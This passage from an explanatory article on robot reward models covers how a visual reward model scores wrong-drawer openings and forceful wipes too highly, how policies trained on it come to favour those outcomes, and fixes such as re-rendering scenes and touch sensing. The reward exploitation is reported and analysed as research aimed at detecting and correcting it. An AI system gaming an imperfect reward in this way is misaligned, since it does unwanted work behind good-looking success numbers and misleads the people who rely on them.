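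The check also worked on videos of the real robot, where the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, its successes 0.34 and all its attempts 0.10. Stopping training early is not a substitute for the check, because in a study with a different starting policy, wrong-drawer failures had already risen slightly a quarter of the way through training and kept rising.

A more basic limitation is that somebody has to name the unwanted outcome in advance. That is easy when the outcome is opening the wrong drawer, but hard when it violates a preference that nobody has put into words. The named qualities in the toast experiment have the same limitation.

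### Putting the upper drawer back

The researchers also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, software returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again and had Robometer score the new pictures. In those pictures, a robot that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have opened nothing.

On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%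 of attempts.

A cruder repair, which gave no reward whenever an unmentioned object had moved by more than a millimetre, failed badly. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far, so nearly all of them earned no reward. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in 25 of 512 attempts.

Rendering the scene again works because the unwanted behaviour moves something the robot should have left alone. It would not help with a robot that yanked the right drawer open, because the pictures would look the same.

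### The same formula applied to force

Luo and colleagues tested wrong objects rather than excess force, but their formula applies to any outcome that a reward scores too highly. In an example with invented numbers, a wiping robot removes a stain gently in 40% of its attempts, by pressing too hard in 20%, and fails in the other 40%. A visual reward model scores the hard wipes slightly higher because they leave the table looking a little cleaner. With β at 0.1, training changes the shares as follows.

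| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.1) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain removed gently | 40% | 0.80 | 2,981 | 54.7% |
| Stain removed by pressing too hard | 20% | 0.85 | 4,915 | 45.1% |
| Stain not removed | 40% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0.1% |

Success rises from 60% to 99.9%, and hard pressing rises from 20% to 45%. In the peeling experiment, tuning on an incomplete reward lowered the success rate, which alerted the researchers to the problem. Here the success rate would give no warning, because a hard wipe counts as a success, just as a dropped plate could when the robot was setting a table.

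Stronger training makes this worse. At β = 0.02, the robot presses hard in 86% of attempts and still succeeds practically 100% of the time. It would never get worse at its task, whereas the robot that opened the wrong drawer eventually did.

Even if the reward model scored both kinds of success at 0.80, hard wipes would rise from 20% to 33% of attempts, because training would replace failures with both kinds of success in their original proportions. To prevent that rise at β = 0.1, the model would have to score hard wipes at about 0.73 or less while still scoring the other kind at 0.80. It would therefore need to detect hard pressing, which it can hardly do from eight pictures in which the two kinds of wipe look alike.

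Experiments are needed to show whether real robots behave this way. Luo and colleagues measured how far the drawers opened and which cube ended up on the block, but did not report how hard the robot pulled or gripped. Force would be fairly easy to measure in a similar experiment, since a physics simulator can calculate contact forces. Researchers could record the force in every attempt before and after training, once with a visual reward and once with a reward for true completion. If force rose only with the visual reward, the reward model would be favouring something that goes with pressing hard. If it rose with both, force would be a good way to succeed, and a more accurate measure of success would not help reduce it.

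In the check before training, the developer could also use a force sensor to label the hard presses in the first few hundred attempts. The developer could then compare their scores with those of gentle successes as well as with the overall average.

### Adding touch to the reward model

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *RARM* that visual rewards can be high for states that look right but are physically wrong. To guard against this, their method compares short clips of a robot's attempt with a video of one successful demonstration, and gives a reward only when it confidently matches a clip to a later point in the demonstration than before.

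Researchers compared one failed attempt at folding cloth with one successful attempt. Using Robometer's estimates of progress, the failure earned 88% as much reward as the success. With RARM, it earned 50% as much. The comparison covered only this pair of attempts, and the researchers used their own rule to convert Robometer's estimates into rewards. RARM also relies entirely on pictures, so it would probably miss excess force too.

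Zhang and colleagues recommend giving reward models force and touch readings because a few frames of video can miss an unstable grasp or the early signs of a failed contact. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on touch alone. Sensors on a gripper's two fingers record how their surfaces deform, inwards and sideways, and the model uses these readings to estimate how much of the task is complete. The training target rises steadily from 0 to 1 in successful demonstrations, stays at 0 in failed ones, and falls again in recordings that the researchers partly played backwards.

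The touch reward provided information that a visual one lacked. During a gear assembly task, the visual reward stopped rising once the gripper reached the gear, while the touch reward kept rising until the task was done. In simulation, adding the touch reward to a basic reward raised success at threading a nut from 34% to 56%. On a real arm, success at picking up a cube was 37% with training on success labels alone and 97% with the touch reward. The gain for inserting a peg was only 10 percentage points.

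Touch alone would not have solved the drawer problem. Wu and colleagues' model works well when objects are in new places because a grasp feels much the same anywhere, but this also means it could not tell apart two drawers with identical handles. It would need a camera for that. The researchers found that combining the touch and camera rewards made training faster.

This touch reward would not prevent excessive force, because software divides all the readings by the largest one in the sequence before they reach the model. Suppose a gentle grip produces readings of 1, 2 and 4, and a grip three times as hard produces 3, 6 and 12. After the division, both become 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the two grips earn the same reward. Wu and colleagues scale the readings to help the model work with different objects, and they wanted a firm grasp rather than a gentle one. They report how often the robot succeeded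 but not how hard it gripped.

Keeping the original readings would let a reward model distinguish the two grips. But the target reaches 1 in a successful demonstration with either grip, so someone who had felt the grip or handled the object afterwards would still have to supply the preference.
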